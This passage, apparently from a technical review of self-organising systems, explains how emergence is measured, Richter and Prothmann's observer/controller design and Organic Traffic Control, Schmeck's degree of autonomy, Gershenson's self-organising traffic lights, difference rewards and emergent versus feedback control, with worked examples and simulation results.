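Seven robots in one zone may be lifting a heavy crate together or stuck at a blocked doorway. The entropy is 0.54 bits in both cases, because the formula includes only the proportion of robots in each zone, not what the users want.

Nafz and colleagues describe a group of lifts in which more order means worse service. Each lift stops at the nearest call in its direction of travel, regardless of the other lifts. Lifts that follow this rule tend to synchronise and move up and down the building together, so they are about as useful as one very large lift and passengers wait longer. In a milder form of the problem, the lifts travel in the same direction but a few floors apart. An observer would have to record their directions to detect this order, because their floors alone would make them look well spread out.

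Low entropy also does not show that the system organised itself. Seven robots in one zone give the same figure whether a supervisor parked them there or they gathered unprompted. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) acknowledges this limitation in a related measure but considers it harmless, since a thermometer also does not show whether heat came from inside or outside a substance. That is reasonable for a general measure of order, but someone responsible for the robots needs to know whether they are following an instruction or doing something nobody asked for, which requires a record of the instructions.

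Very different arrangements can also have the same entropy. For example, the value does not change if the seven robots move together to another zone. *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* objects more broadly that there are many kinds of organisation and entropy does not distinguish between them. One improvement, described in the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), is to use a divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A divergence would register the robots' move to another zone, but it would not show whether the move was good.

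An observer has to judge whether a pattern is harmful by the user's criteria, such as the passengers' waiting time. Even if the observer can measure waiting time directly, measuring order as well is useful because it may reveal a harmful pattern before it has done much harm.

### Detecting a harmful cluster

Richter tested this possibility in a simulation of caged chickens. When one bird in a crowded cage is wounded, others chase and peck it, forming a swarm around it that no bird intends. Farmers can lose up to half of their birds this way.

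The simulated cage was a grid of 30 by 30 squares with 40 chickens. A wounded chicken started with 70 to 80 units of energy and lost one for each peck. The observer could use only the birds' positions and headings and the number killed, which a camera above the cage might have recorded. It had no data on how much energy a wounded bird had left. At every time step, it calculated the relative emergence of the horizontal positions, the vertical positions and the headings.

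In a run without intervention, the value for the horizontal positions rose from about 0.25 to 0.6 or more as the birds gathered, stayed high while they pecked, and fell after the victim died. The rise came early enough to serve as a warning, so Richter could set a threshold above which the controller would act.

Richter admitted that the measure could in theory confuse a dangerous cluster with a harmless arrangement with the same entropy, but found that high values did identify dangerous clusters in practice. The simulated chickens gather only around a wounded bird, so the harmless arrangements rarely arise. The threshold works because Richter already knew what kind of order was harmful in this cage. In a warehouse where robots gather for good reasons as well as bad ones, the same threshold would cause many false alarms.

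### False alarms and delay

If an alarm depends on a single reading, a threshold low enough to catch small but persistent changes also causes false alarms. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that partly avoids this problem by accumulating evidence over time.

Their method treats each observation of the swarm as a list of numbers, for example the robots' coordinates and velocities. In the basic version, these numbers vary independently until the change. When the robots begin to move in a new pattern, many of the numbers start to vary together, along a few shared directions. The method estimates those directions from a window of w observations and calculates a score, Z, for how strongly the observation just before the window lies along them. It then updates a running total:

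S_t = max(0, S_{t−1}) + Z_t − Δ

The allowance Δ is larger than the average score in normal operation but smaller than the average score after a change, so the total normally stays near zero and tends to climb after a change. The method raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, b.

Lee and colleagues chose the threshold b by simulating normal operation many times. With ten numbers per observation, two shared directions and a window of 50, they aimed for an average of 5,000 observations before a false alarm. A threshold of 30.82 produced an average of 4,965. After a real change, the total keeps climbing and will almost certainly reach the threshold eventually, so a detection rate would mean little without a deadline, and they measure performance by the delay instead.

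They also derive an approximate formula for the average delay:

delay ≈ 2 ln γ / (A − d(1 + ln(A/d))) + w

Here γ is the average number of observations before a false alarm, d is the number of shared directions, and A is the average score after the change, in units of the background noise. If the new pattern is as strong as the noise in each direction, A is about 3.36 in the case above, and the delay is about 103 observations. Fifty of these come from waiting for the window to fill. Doubling γ to 10,000, which halves the false alarm rate, adds only about four observations. Weaker changes take much longer to detect. If the pattern is half as strong, the window has to be longer, and even with a window of 100 the delay is nearly 400 observations.

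These figures assume random noise of a known level, and real swarms do not fully meet that assumption. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to the trajectories of robotic swarms, but mainly to illustrate how it behaves, and they assessed false alarms and delay on simulated data. On the simulated data, they compared it with a method that applies a threshold to the latest window alone. The accumulating method detected changes much faster when they were weak relative to the noise, while the single-window method was sometimes faster when they were strong. An engineer who does not know how strong a change to expect can run both methods and act on the first alarm, although both thresholds then have to be higher to keep false alarms equally rare.

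Like Mnif and Müller-Schloer's measure, Lee and colleagues' method detects changes but does not show whether they are bad. A planned merger of two swarms could set off the same alarm as an accidental one.

### Detection without a central observer

Lee and colleagues' method needs data from the whole swarm in one place, which brings back the problem of location messages. In *SyncSBC* (Raveendra, Mattson and Brown, 2026), each small wheeled robot instead uses recent readings from its single distance sensor to estimate what the whole swarm is doing.

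A neural network learned to recognise swarm behaviours from recordings of swarms that had settled into a known one, such as gathering in the centre, circling or spreading out. Each robot's recording was labelled with the behaviour of the whole swarm, so the network learned to identify that behaviour from a single robot's data. In operation, the robots compare their estimates of the swarm's behaviour with their neighbours' and reach a shared conclusion. To save communication capacity, a robot sends a message only when its estimate has changed enough relative to its disagreement with its neighbours.

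In tests on real robots, the system identified robots that had stopped or were moving abnormally. Raveendra and colleagues also report a low "synchronisation delay", the time between the first and last robots reaching the correct conclusion. This excludes the time the first robot takes to reach it, so a swarm could have a low delay and still react late. The network also has to assign probabilities that add up to one across the behaviours it learned in training. It therefore has no category for a new kind of collective behaviour, which might be what a supervisor of a self-organising system most wants to know about.

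*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a way to detect antagonistic robots in a swarm without a list of collective behaviours. A neural network estimates how likely each robot's motion is, given the swarm's positions in the area it is supposed to cover, and a detection rule classifies each robot as normal or antagonistic. The 2025 version was designed, using simulations and hardware experiments, to correct weaknesses in an earlier version that mattered most against more advanced antagonistic strategies.

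Testing individual robots works well for finding a faulty or hostile member of a swarm. It works less well when harm comes from interactions between members, because each member may be behaving normally. When lifts bunch together, for example, each one still follows its usual rule of stopping at the nearest call, so only a measurement of the whole group shows the problem.

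## An observer and a controller placed above the system

Detecting a harmful pattern is useful only if someone or something can act on it. In organic computing, the controller does this using figures it receives from the observer. Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006) proposed a general design for the pair in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*.

The design lists the functions such a unit needs and lets the engineer choose the methods. When the working system below it, such as a set of traffic signals, leaves the acceptance space, the unit should guide the system back rather than stop and reset it.

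### From a situation to an action

The controller stores rules, each consisting of a situation, an action and a score for how well the action has worked in that situation. When the observer reports a situation, the controller finds the rules that match it and carries out the action with the best score. This step involves no learning, so it is fast.

The controller then waits for a fixed time before judging the result. Richter, whose 2009 thesis develops the design, explains that without this delay the controller might credit an action with the effects of an earlier one, or add a second correction before the first had taken effect. After the delay, the observer reports the new situation, and the controller raises or lowers the rule's score according to the goals.

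Prothmann (2011), in *Organic Traffic Control*, applied this procedure to traffic signals. Here, a situation is a list of traffic flows, one for each group of signals at a junction, and an action is a signal plan, which sets the length of each green phase. The most important parts of the score are the average delay that the rule predicts and a fitness value, which reflects how accurate its predictions have been.

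Suppose two rules recommend plan A for the current traffic. One predicts a delay of 30 seconds and has a fitness of 0.8, and the other predicts 40 seconds and has a fitness of 0.2. The controller weights the predictions by fitness, which gives 32 seconds for plan A. A third rule recommends plan B and predicts 31 seconds, so the controller chooses plan B. If the measured delay is 41 seconds, the controller corrects the third rule. Prothmann used a learning rate of 0.2, which moves the prediction of an established rule a fifth of the way towards the measurement, here from 31 to 33 seconds. The next time the same traffic occurs, the controller will choose plan A.

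Prothmann also tested how often the controller should reconsider the plan. In a simulated morning at one junction, the average delay was 22.9 seconds when the controller did so after every signal cycle, 23.0 seconds after every second cycle and 23.8 seconds after every third. Prothmann chose every second cycle, because reconsidering after every cycle cut the average delay by only a tenth of a second and required 32 per cent more searches for new plans.

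### Trying new rules in a simulator

Many learning programs find good actions by trying random ones. At a junction this would be unacceptable, because most random signal plans would cause long queues. The controller therefore has a second level, which creates new rules and tries them in a simulation before the first level can use them.

The second level starts when no stored rule matches the traffic. Prothmann's version uses an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps eight signal plans, combines and randomly alters them to produce 24 more, simulates the traffic under each, and keeps the best eight for the next round. The main experiments ran up to twelve rounds. The way the plans are encoded guarantees that every phase lasts at least its minimum time and that no cycle exceeds two minutes.

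Such a search can take several minutes while drivers wait. In the meantime, the first level checks which stored rules have plans with enough green time for the measured flows. Of these, it copies the rule whose original traffic was most similar to the present traffic and widens the copy to cover the new situation. If no stored plan has enough green time, the junction uses a default plan.

When the search finishes, the controller stores the best plan as a new rule. The rule applies to flows within 60 vehicles per hour per lane of those in the simulation. Narrowing this margin to 40 vehicles reduced the average delay by 0.3 seconds but required about 60 per cent more searches.

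A plan that works well in the simulator may work less well on the road, because every simulation simplifies. The first level can correct small errors by adjusting the rule's score after use. But if the model omits something important, such as a school entrance beside the junction, every plan the search produces will fail to account for it. Richter notes that if the model and reality differ too much, someone or something has to update the model.

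### Why the system must work without its controller

Richter and Prothmann require the working system to keep running if the observer and controller stop, even if it performs less well. Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer, in *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing*, illustrate this with a heater. In a conventional design, a single controller reads the temperature and switches the heater on and off, so the heating fails if the controller does. In their design, the heater has its own simple control loop, and the unit above only adjusts it. If that unit fails, the room may be a little too warm or cold, but it still has heating.

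This requirement matters for human control as well as for reliability. An operator who distrusts the controller can switch it off without shutting down the service. If the service depended on the controller, people would have a strong reason to leave the controller on even when it was behaving badly.

A controller can also fail by continuing to send bad commands, which is harder to handle. Prothmann leaves the safety mechanisms in the ordinary signal equipment, which still prevents conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time, whatever plan it receives. A traffic engineer also has to specify which settings the controller may change and within what limits. These measures block dangerous plans, but a plan that only causes long queues could still pass.

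Kantert and colleagues concede that for organic systems "good behaviour cannot be proven", because these systems learn their responses during operation and follow no fixed control law. Engineers therefore have to measure how well such a system performs.

### Three kinds of intervention

Schmeck distinguishes three kinds of control action. A controller can change the parts' environment, the communication between them, or their local behaviour.

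Changing the environment is useful when the controller cannot change the parts directly. In Richter's simulation of caged chickens, the controller used noise to influence the birds. On a road, it could change a speed limit. Richter points out that this works only if the parts can sense the change and respond to it. He also notes that the boundary between a system and its environment is often unclear.

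Changing communication means altering which parts exchange messages or count as neighbours. It can redirect a large group without rewriting the rules each part follows. It is probably the least predictable of the three, because the effect depends on how the parts react to their new neighbours. Richter also includes changes to the number of parts in this category, which alter every part's neighbourhood.

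The most direct method is to change local behaviour, for example by updating a robot's software or giving it a new objective. But the controller needs access to each part and a way to determine which local change will produce the desired result in the whole system.

### Lifts that bunch together

A single example makes the three kinds of intervention easier to compare. Lifts that always stop at the nearest call tend to bunch together, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose two lifts each need 150 seconds for a round trip plus 10 seconds for every stop, and passengers make a new call every 30 seconds. If the lifts are evenly spaced, each passes a given point 90 seconds after the other, so it stops for three calls and completes its round in 180 seconds.

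Now suppose a passenger holds a door open, so that the second lift runs 60 seconds behind the first, and the first runs 120 seconds behind the second. The second lift has two calls to answer and the first has four. The second therefore finishes its round 20 seconds sooner, and the 60-second gap shrinks to 40. After another round it is about 7 seconds, and the lifts are almost together although both have followed their rule correctly.

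If passengers arrive at random, their average wait is

W = (g₁² + g₂²) / (2 × (g₁ + g₂))

where g₁ and g₂ are the two gaps. Evenly spaced lifts give an average wait of 45 seconds. After the door delay it is 50 seconds, then 59, and then about 84. An observer that measured only the average wait might attribute the first small increase to heavier use of the building. One that also measured the gaps between the lifts would have a clear warning two rounds before the wait became very long.

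The controller could change local behaviour by holding the following lift for 30 seconds, which would restore even spacing at once but delay the passengers inside. It could change communication by having the lifts signal to each other which calls they will answer, so that the leading lift leaves some for the one behind. Or it could change the environment with a display in the lobby that directs passengers to a particular lift. Each option needs different equipment and inconveniences different people, so the choice depends partly on the owner's goals.

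Prothmann lists lift groups among the existing applications of the observer/controller design, which is used there to prevent bunching. The figures above come only from the simplified example. In a real building, the benefit would depend on the number of lifts and the pattern of calls.

### One controller or many

Engineers can place a single observer/controller above the whole system, give each part its own, or do both. A central observer/controller has information about the whole system and gives the user one place to set goals and intervene. Richter chose to study the central version because developers must always be able to guarantee "ultimate human control" if unexpected behaviour emerges. But the amount of data and computation grows with the number of parts, and if the central observer/controller fails, all supervision is lost.

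With a controller on each part, no single failure does this, and each controller has a much smaller problem to solve. But each has only a limited view. Another difficulty, according to Kantert and colleagues, is that when controllers share an environment, each one's adjustment changes what is best for the others, and the system can become unstable if they all keep reacting. They give automated share trading as an example.

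Limited information is not always a disadvantage. Richter describes a comparison of central and distributed controllers in which agents had to share resources in four scenarios with increasing levels of conflict. The central controller did better only when there was little conflict, and the distributed controllers were more efficient as conflict increased. The researchers had expected the central controller to do at least as well as the distributed ones in every scenario. The results suggested a system that could switch between central and distributed control.

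In a multi-level system, each part has its own controller, and another controller supervises the group. Richter compares this to a company in which senior managers do not make every low-level decision. The upper controller's task is manageable because it makes fewer, more general choices. However, a person investigating a fault may have to determine which level caused it.

### Organic Traffic Control

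Organic Traffic Control is the most detailed application of the design. Engineers usually calculate signal plans from past traffic counts and switch between them at set times of day. Prothmann uses counts from a main road in Karlsruhe to show why this can fail. On the afternoon of Sunday 27 June 2010, traffic fell sharply while Germany played England in the football World Cup, which an ordinary Sunday timetable would not have allowed for.

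Sommer, in *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system*, describes the system as four layers:

- **Layer 0** is the junction with its ordinary signal controller and its detectors, usually wire loops under the road surface.
- **Layer 1** observes the traffic, selects a signal plan from the stored rules and updates their scores.
- **Layer 2** searches for new plans in a simulator.
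- **Layer 3** lets the user monitor the system and set its goals.

Neighbouring junctions can also exchange data to coordinate their signals.

The goal is a single number, a weighted sum of quantities such as delay, stops and queue length. Prothmann explains that separate goals would produce many plans with different compromises, and a controller that chooses automatically needs a rule for choosing among them. In the experiments, the number was the average delay per vehicle, so a full bus counted for no more than a car with one occupant. At that stage the system considered only private traffic, and Sommer listed priority for buses and trams as future work.

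### Two junctions in Hamburg

Prothmann simulated two real junctions in Hamburg, K7 with three arms and K3 with four. The traffic data came from a count on a working day between 6 a.m. and 7 p.m. The baseline was the plans the city used, which changed with the time of day. Each simulation covered three consecutive days. The controller started the first day with no rules and kept what it had learned for the second and third. Prothmann ran every simulation ten times with different random arrivals and averaged the results.

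The second level had two versions. One evaluated new plans with Webster's formula, a standard approximation of the delay at fixed-time signals, and the other with AIMSUN, a program that simulates individual vehicles. The table gives the reduction in average delay compared with the city's plans.

| Junction | How the controller tested new plans | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | Webster's formula | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
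| K7 | AIMSUN | 15.4% | 16.1% | 16.6% |
| K3 | Webster's formula | 20.9% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| K3 | AIMSUN | 20.8% | 21.1% | 23.2% |

Most of the improvement appeared on the first day, so the system did not need long training. At K3, the AIMSUN version averaged 145 searches on the first day and 33 on the third, because by then stored rules covered most of the traffic.

The controller did slightly worse than the city's plans at K3 at the start of the morning peak. To smooth out random variation, the observer averaged the traffic over the last ten signal cycles, which can take up to 20 minutes. When traffic increased quickly, the average was too low and the controller chose unsuitable plans. Averaging over fewer cycles would have let the controller react sooner, but chance fluctuations would also have affected its choices more.

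Two features of the experiment make the results look better than they otherwise might. First, AIMSUN also simulated the "real" street, so the AIMSUN version tested its plans in a nearly perfect model of that street. This probably didn't matter much, since Webster's formula gave most of the same improvement. Second, and more importantly, the organic junctions had traffic detectors, while the city's timed plans did not respond to traffic at all, so some of the gain may come from having current data. A comparison with an established adaptive system such as SCOOT, which Sommer describes as one of the first to succeed in the field, would have shown how much the learning contributed.

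### Coordinating neighbouring junctions

A junction that minimises its own delay may stop vehicles that its neighbour has just released. Prothmann therefore let the junctions arrange "green waves", in which a group of vehicles reaches each signal as it turns green. The junctions use local traffic data to choose partners along the busiest streams. The partners agree on a common cycle length, then set the time difference between their green phases. They repeat the process when traffic changes, without a central computer.

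Prothmann tested this on a simulated grid of six junctions over four hours, comparing it with the same learning junctions without coordination. Coordination reduced stops by 9.3 per cent and fuel consumption by about 6 per cent, but average travel time did not change. A common cycle is often longer than the best cycle for an individual junction, so the extra waiting cancelled the time saved by stopping less often.

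The benefits were also uneven. While a green wave served one direction of a main road, drivers going the other way stopped more often and took longer than they would have without coordination. This does not show up in an average over the whole network, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

Choosing partners from local data can also give a poor result for the whole network. For example, three streams might run south through the grid and two east, with a total of 1,800 vehicles an hour in each direction. A southbound vehicle passes two junctions. It reaches the first at a random moment, so a green wave can save it only the stop at the second. An eastbound vehicle passes three junctions and can avoid two stops. Coordinating the eastbound streams would save up to 3,600 stops an hour, compared with 1,800 for the southbound ones. But if the busiest single stream runs south, the junctions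 coordinate that one first, which blocks coordination of both eastbound streams.

Prothmann added a Regional Manager to deal with such cases. It collects traffic flows from all the junctions, estimates how many vehicles each combination of green waves would help, and assigns the junctions their partners. Its search is quick but does not guarantee the best combination. The junctions still settle the cycle length and timing themselves. This is a clear case for a multi-level design, because the upper level makes only the decision that requires a view of the whole network.

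### From simulation to the street

There is no good evidence that Organic Traffic Control has ever run on real streets. A news article, *Organic traffic lights* (2009), reported that "tests at busy junctions in Hamburg" had reduced stops, delays and journey times, which sounds like a street trial. But Prothmann, whom the article quotes, wrote in the thesis two years later that all the experiments were simulations. The Hamburg tests almost certainly simulated real junctions using real traffic counts. Researchers who later added traffic forecasting to the system also tested it on simulated Hamburg traffic.

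Prothmann considered a street installation feasible. Each junction would need detectors for every signal group and a small computer to run the searches, and the expected fuel savings would justify the extra energy use. Sommer was more cautious, writing that the system still needed mechanisms to ensure that it behaved correctly. It also could not yet detect accidents or anticipate congestion. If it learned to redirect drivers around a blockage, too many might take the same alternative route and cause another jam.

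### How much control is left to the user

Schmeck's degree of autonomy is an attempt to measure how far a system with a controller governs itself. It begins with two quantities, both logarithms of a number of possible configurations. The internal variability, Vi, counts the configurations of the working system. The external variability, Ve, counts the configurations that the user can choose for the system and its controller together. The difference is the complexity reduction:

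R = Vi − Ve

The static degree of autonomy is this reduction as a share of the internal variability:

α = R / Vi

Ten junctions with 16 possible settings each have 16¹⁰ configurations in total, so Vi is 40 bits, using logarithms to base 2. If the user only picks one of four objectives, Ve is 2 bits, R is 38 bits and α is 0.95. If the user had no choice, α would be 1, which is full autonomy.

The static degree depends on what the user could do. Schmeck's dynamic degree, β, depends on what the user actually does over a period of time:

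β = ∫(vi(t) − ve(t)) dt / ∫vi(t) dt

Here vi is the rate at which control actions reach the working system, in bits, and ve is the rate at which the user supplies them. Suppose each of the ten junctions changes its setting ten times in an hour. Each change is a choice among 16 settings, so it carries 4 bits, and the total is 400 bits. If the user changes the objective once, β is 398/400, or 0.995. If the user instead dictates every setting through the controller for half the hour, they supply 200 of the 400 bits and β falls to 0.5.

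Schmeck defines controlled self-organisation as a small static degree (α) together with a high dynamic degree (β), which means that the user has many ways to intervene but rarely needs them. The example with four objectives does not fit this definition well because its static degree is high. Suppose the city also lets the user set every junction individually. The user can then supply 42 bits and α falls to −0.05, but β stays close to 1 as long as the user leaves the junctions alone.

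The measure usefully separates the power to intervene from its use. But it weights all configurations equally, which can be badly misleading. A switch that returns all ten junctions to their old timetable adds only one bit to the user's side and lowers α from 0.95 to 0.925, although it may be the most valuable control the user has. Similarly, the choice among four objectives supplies only 2 bits, but it determines what the controller will try to achieve with the other 38.

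A low α can also make the user's control look greater than it is. A user who can set every junction individually has about a trillion combinations to choose from, and no practical way to find a good one during a traffic jam. The value of α depends on how finely the engineer divides the settings. With 32 settings per junction instead of 16, Vi rises to 50 bits and the α of the four-objective system rises to 0.96, although its user has lost no control.

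## Steering through local rules, rewards and surroundings

An observer/controller measures the whole system and corrects it. Designers can also steer a system by choosing what each part senses, which rule it follows or what earns it a reward. The parts then produce the overall behaviour through their interactions, and nobody has to send commands while the system runs. This approach suits strongly self-organising systems, which have no central planner to correct. It is difficult because designers want a particular overall behaviour but can set only the parts and their surroundings.

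### Satisfaction, friction and mediators

Gershenson, in *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems*, treats each part of a system as an agent with a goal. Its satisfaction, σ, is a number from 0 to 1 for how fully it has reached that goal. The system has a satisfaction too, which depends on those of its parts:

σ_sys = f(σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ, w₀, w₁, …, wₙ)

The weights w₁ to wₙ represent how much each part matters to the whole, and w₀ is a constant offset. If all drivers in a city count equally, f is their average satisfaction. A city can favour buses or ambulances by giving them larger weights.

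Raising the satisfaction of one part may lower that of others. Gershenson measures this effect as friction:

φᵢ = (−Δσᵢ − Δσ_sys × (n − 1)) / n

Here Δσᵢ is the change in part i's own satisfaction, Δσ_sys is the change in the system's, and n is the number of parts. A positive φ means friction, and a negative φ means synergy. Suppose one of five drivers pushes into a junction that is not clear, which raises that driver's satisfaction by 0.2 and lowers that of each of the other four by 0.1. Gershenson describes friction as a loss to others that exceeds the gain, so this is friction, since the others lose 0.4 in total. The formula gives the same result if Δσ_sys is the average change among the other four drivers, because φ is then (−0.2 + 0.1 × 4)/5 = 0.04. But if Δσ_sys is the average over all five, it equals −0.04 and φ is −0.008, which counts as synergy. An engineer who uses the formula should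 therefore leave part i out of the average.

A mediator is anything that constrains a system's parts so that they obstruct each other less, such as traffic lights or the convention of driving on one side of the road. When part B obstructs part A, a mediator can have A work around B, have B give way, or have both adjust. It can also force B to change or remove B, which makes sense only if B contributes little or does a lot of harm. Gershenson compares self-organising systems to teenagers, who have their own goals and can be steered but not tightly controlled.

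The function f is often unknown. An engineer can estimate it by removing or altering parts and observing the effect on the whole, but the estimate may go out of date as the system changes. Gershenson therefore has designers move back and forth between describing, modelling, simulating, installing and evaluating the system. His method is mostly a vocabulary for doing this, and its value depends on what people build with it.

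### Traffic lights that count cars

Gershenson's main example is a set of traffic lights that coordinate without exchanging messages, using a rule given in *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights* (Gershenson, 2008). At every time step, each junction adds the number of cars approaching its red light, moving or stopped, to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold (41 in the experiments), the lights change and the total returns to zero.

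Under this rule a single car waits 41 steps for a green light, while a group of four waits only 11. A lone car therefore tends to wait until others join it, forming a platoon that often gets a green light before it reaches the next junction. Platoons leave empty stretches of road between them, which crossing platoons can use. Here the cars carry information between junctions, whereas the junctions in Organic Traffic Control negotiate a common cycle length.

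In heavy traffic the total reached 41 so quickly that the lights changed almost constantly, and this version did worse than lights with random timing. Gershenson then required at least 20 steps between changes. A third version also avoided splitting platoons by not changing the lights while a car on the green street was within four car lengths of the junction, unless more than three cars were approaching.

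Gershenson tested these rules on a simulated grid of ten streets by ten, with up to 2,000 cars and a one-in-ten chance that a car would turn at each junction. He compared them with two fixed timetables, one that changed all the lights together and one that arranged green waves in two directions. On average, the third version of the rule raised speeds by 30 per cent, halved the number of stopped cars and cut waiting time to a seventh.

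A fixed timetable is easy to beat when traffic varies, but the third version also did better than a simple responsive rule that changes the lights once three cars have stopped. A more serious problem is that cars could enter the grid only when there was room, and the waiting times do not include the queues that would have formed outside it in a real city. The streets also had one lane each, and Gershenson ran each method only once at each traffic level.

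Gershenson (2007), in *Design and Control of Self-organizing Systems*, describes the project as "almost ready to be deployed in a real city". By then the project included a simulation of a real street in Brussels, but this is still evidence from simulation, like the evidence for Organic Traffic Control.

People keep some control over such lights by setting the threshold, the minimum time between changes and how much each road user adds to the count. An ambulance could add more than one, and a pedestrian could add to the count by pressing a button. But the rule has no setting for average delay, so a traffic engineer who wants shorter delays has to find by trial which threshold produces them. Gershenson reports discouraging early results from attempts to adjust the settings automatically as traffic density changes.

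### Rewarding the parts

If the parts can learn, the designer can choose their rewards and leave them to find their own rules. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, of NASA's Ames Research Center, named the study of this approach "collective intelligence". In *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (1999), they ask which rewards for the individual parts will give a high score for the whole when the parts pursue them.

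If each part is rewarded for its own result, the parts may overuse a shared resource, as drivers do when they all choose the same fast road. Rewarding every part with the whole system's score removes this conflict, but it makes the effect of each part's own action hard to detect. In a network of 1,000 routers, one router may make a good choice and still receive a lower score because of what the other 999 did. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to a signal lost in noise, and the problem gets worse as the system grows.

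Their solution is the difference reward, which is the global score minus the score with that part removed:

Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never been born. It aligns each part with the whole because nothing part i does can affect the subtracted term, so any change in the part's behaviour changes its reward Dᵢ and the system's score G by the same amount. This holds only if the subtracted term leaves out the part's later effects on others as well as the part itself. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other parts.

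### Three drivers and two roads

Three drivers each choose between two roads. On road A, each driver's delay equals the number of drivers on it. On road B, the delay is always 2.5.

| Drivers on A | Cost to each driver on A | Total cost to all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |

If the drivers consider only their own costs, the first takes road A. The second would have a cost of 2 on A and 2.5 on B, so also takes A. The third would have a cost of 3 on A, so takes B. The total cost is 6.5, although 6 is possible.

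Each driver now receives the difference reward, with G equal to minus the total cost. If the second driver joins A, the total cost is 6.5, and without that driver it would be 3.5, so the reward is −3. This is made up of the driver's own cost of 2 and the extra cost of 1 to the driver already there. The reward on B is higher, at −2.5, so the second driver takes B, as does the third, who faces the same choice. The first driver stays on A with a reward of −1, and the total cost is 6.

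The second driver's delay is now 2.5 instead of 2, while the first driver's is 1 instead of 2. This arrangement works for routers because their designer chooses their goals. Wolpert and Tumer point out that designers of artificial systems control the agents' entire "psychology", while regulators have to work with people's existing goals. Human drivers would need an incentive, such as a toll on A equal to the delay each driver causes the others.

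### From data networks to wildfires

Selfish routing can make extra capacity harmful, an effect known as Braess' paradox. In one of Wolpert and Tumer's examples, six travellers divide equally between two routes, and each has a travel penalty of 83. A short new road then connects the routes. Each traveller switches whenever doing so seems to lower their own penalty, and all six end up with a penalty of 92.

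Wolpert and Tumer simulated the same problem in data networks of 5 to 18 routers. Under shortest-path routing, each router sends its packets by the route with the lowest cost for those packets. In one network with three units of traffic, adding a link raised the average cost per packet from 66.5 to 73.0. When the routers learned from difference rewards instead, adding the link lowered it from 66.7 to 64.5. Across all the networks, the average cost was up to 32 per cent higher with shortest-path routing than with difference rewards.

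In these comparisons, however, about half of the learning routers' decisions came from a calculation that used the traffic load at every router. Without it, the learning routers only matched shortest-path routing in that network and did worse in a larger one, although even a little help from the calculation was enough for them to outperform it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the reward is useful than that routers can learn from it using local information alone.

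The second term of the difference reward describes something that did not happen, so it has to be calculated. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, calculated it by rerunning a simulator. Eight units (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fought a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. After each step, the program replayed that step once for each unit, leaving out that unit's water or firebreak but keeping the same randomness in the fire's spread. The unit's reward was the extra burning in the replay. Moghaddasi scored each run by how long the cells burned, up to a cap, averaged over the map, so lower scores were better. Units that learned from difference rewards scored 20.9 per cent, and units with a shared reward scored 26.6 per cent. Difference rewards gave the better score in all eight pairs of runs.

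This method requires a simulator, because a real fire cannot be rerun. The simulator must be able to return to any moment and do an extra run for every unit at every step. A rough estimate can sometimes replace these extra runs. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) describes robots whose rewards covered only the time of a single action, so a simple extrapolation of their paths could provide the estimate. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same comparison, with one agent removed, to training AI agents that work together.

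Another way to save computation is to train a neural network to estimate each part's contribution. Moghaddasi also tested this. The networks predicted the team's overall results well, accounting for about 90 per cent of the variation, but their estimates of what individual actions contributed were 9 to 42 times too large. Units that learned from such estimates did no better than units with a shared reward. Checking only the overall predictions would not have revealed this problem.

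Even an exact difference reward can discourage backup. If two crews treat the same cell in the same way, removing either one changes nothing, so both earn zero for it, even though the cell would have burned if neither had treated it. Designers who want spare capacity in case a unit fails have to include it in the global score.

### Emergent control against feedback control

*Emergent Control* (Dittrich and Kreyssig, 2011) compares ordinary feedback control with emergent control, which steers a system through local rules. A feedback controller measures the quantity people care about and corrects it. In emergent control, someone translates the goal into rules for the parts, and no unit measures the overall result.

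Their first test problem is to keep the number of objects, x, at a target, x_r. A feedback controller counts the objects and adds or removes them at a rate of k(x_r − x), where k sets how fast it corrects. In the emergent version, new objects appear at a constant rate of k × x_r, and each existing object has a fixed chance of disappearing, also set by k. Both versions follow the same equation:

dx/dt = k × x_r − k × x

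Suppose the target is 100, k is 0.1 and there are 150 objects. The feedback controller removes five objects per unit of time. In the emergent version, ten appear and about 15 disappear, for a net loss of about five. Once there are 100 objects, the feedback controller makes no changes, but in the emergent version ten objects still appear and ten disappear per unit of time, so it uses more resources to run.

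To compare robustness, Dittrich and Kreyssig simulated both versions on a grid of 10,000 cells with a target of 2,500 objects. The emergent version reached the target almost at once and stayed close to it. The feedback version took at least 20 steps to get near the target and kept oscillating, with larger swings when the target was raised to 5,000. Dittrich and Kreyssig conclude that feedback tends to need fewer resources, but also tends to become unstable when the system is large, decentralised or heavily disturbed.

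The simulation only weakly supports such a general conclusion. The feedback controller added objects at one side of the grid and counted them over the rest, so its corrections probably took effect too late. A better-tuned controller might have oscillated less. The comparison also did not count the work of measuring. Dittrich and Kreyssig themselves call the quantitative comparison "not convincing yet".

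The second test problem is to control how many clusters form in a population of numbers. At each step the program picks three numbers at random, finds the one furthest from their average, and replaces a randomly chosen member of the population with a copy of that number, changed by a small random amount. Clusters form on their own, and larger populations tend to have more of them. Dittrich and Kreyssig could not derive this relationship mathematically, so they ran the program with many population sizes and recorded the number of clusters. A user who wants a certain number of clusters can look up the population size that produces it. A feedback controller could easily count the clusters, but it is unclear what it should do to add or remove one.

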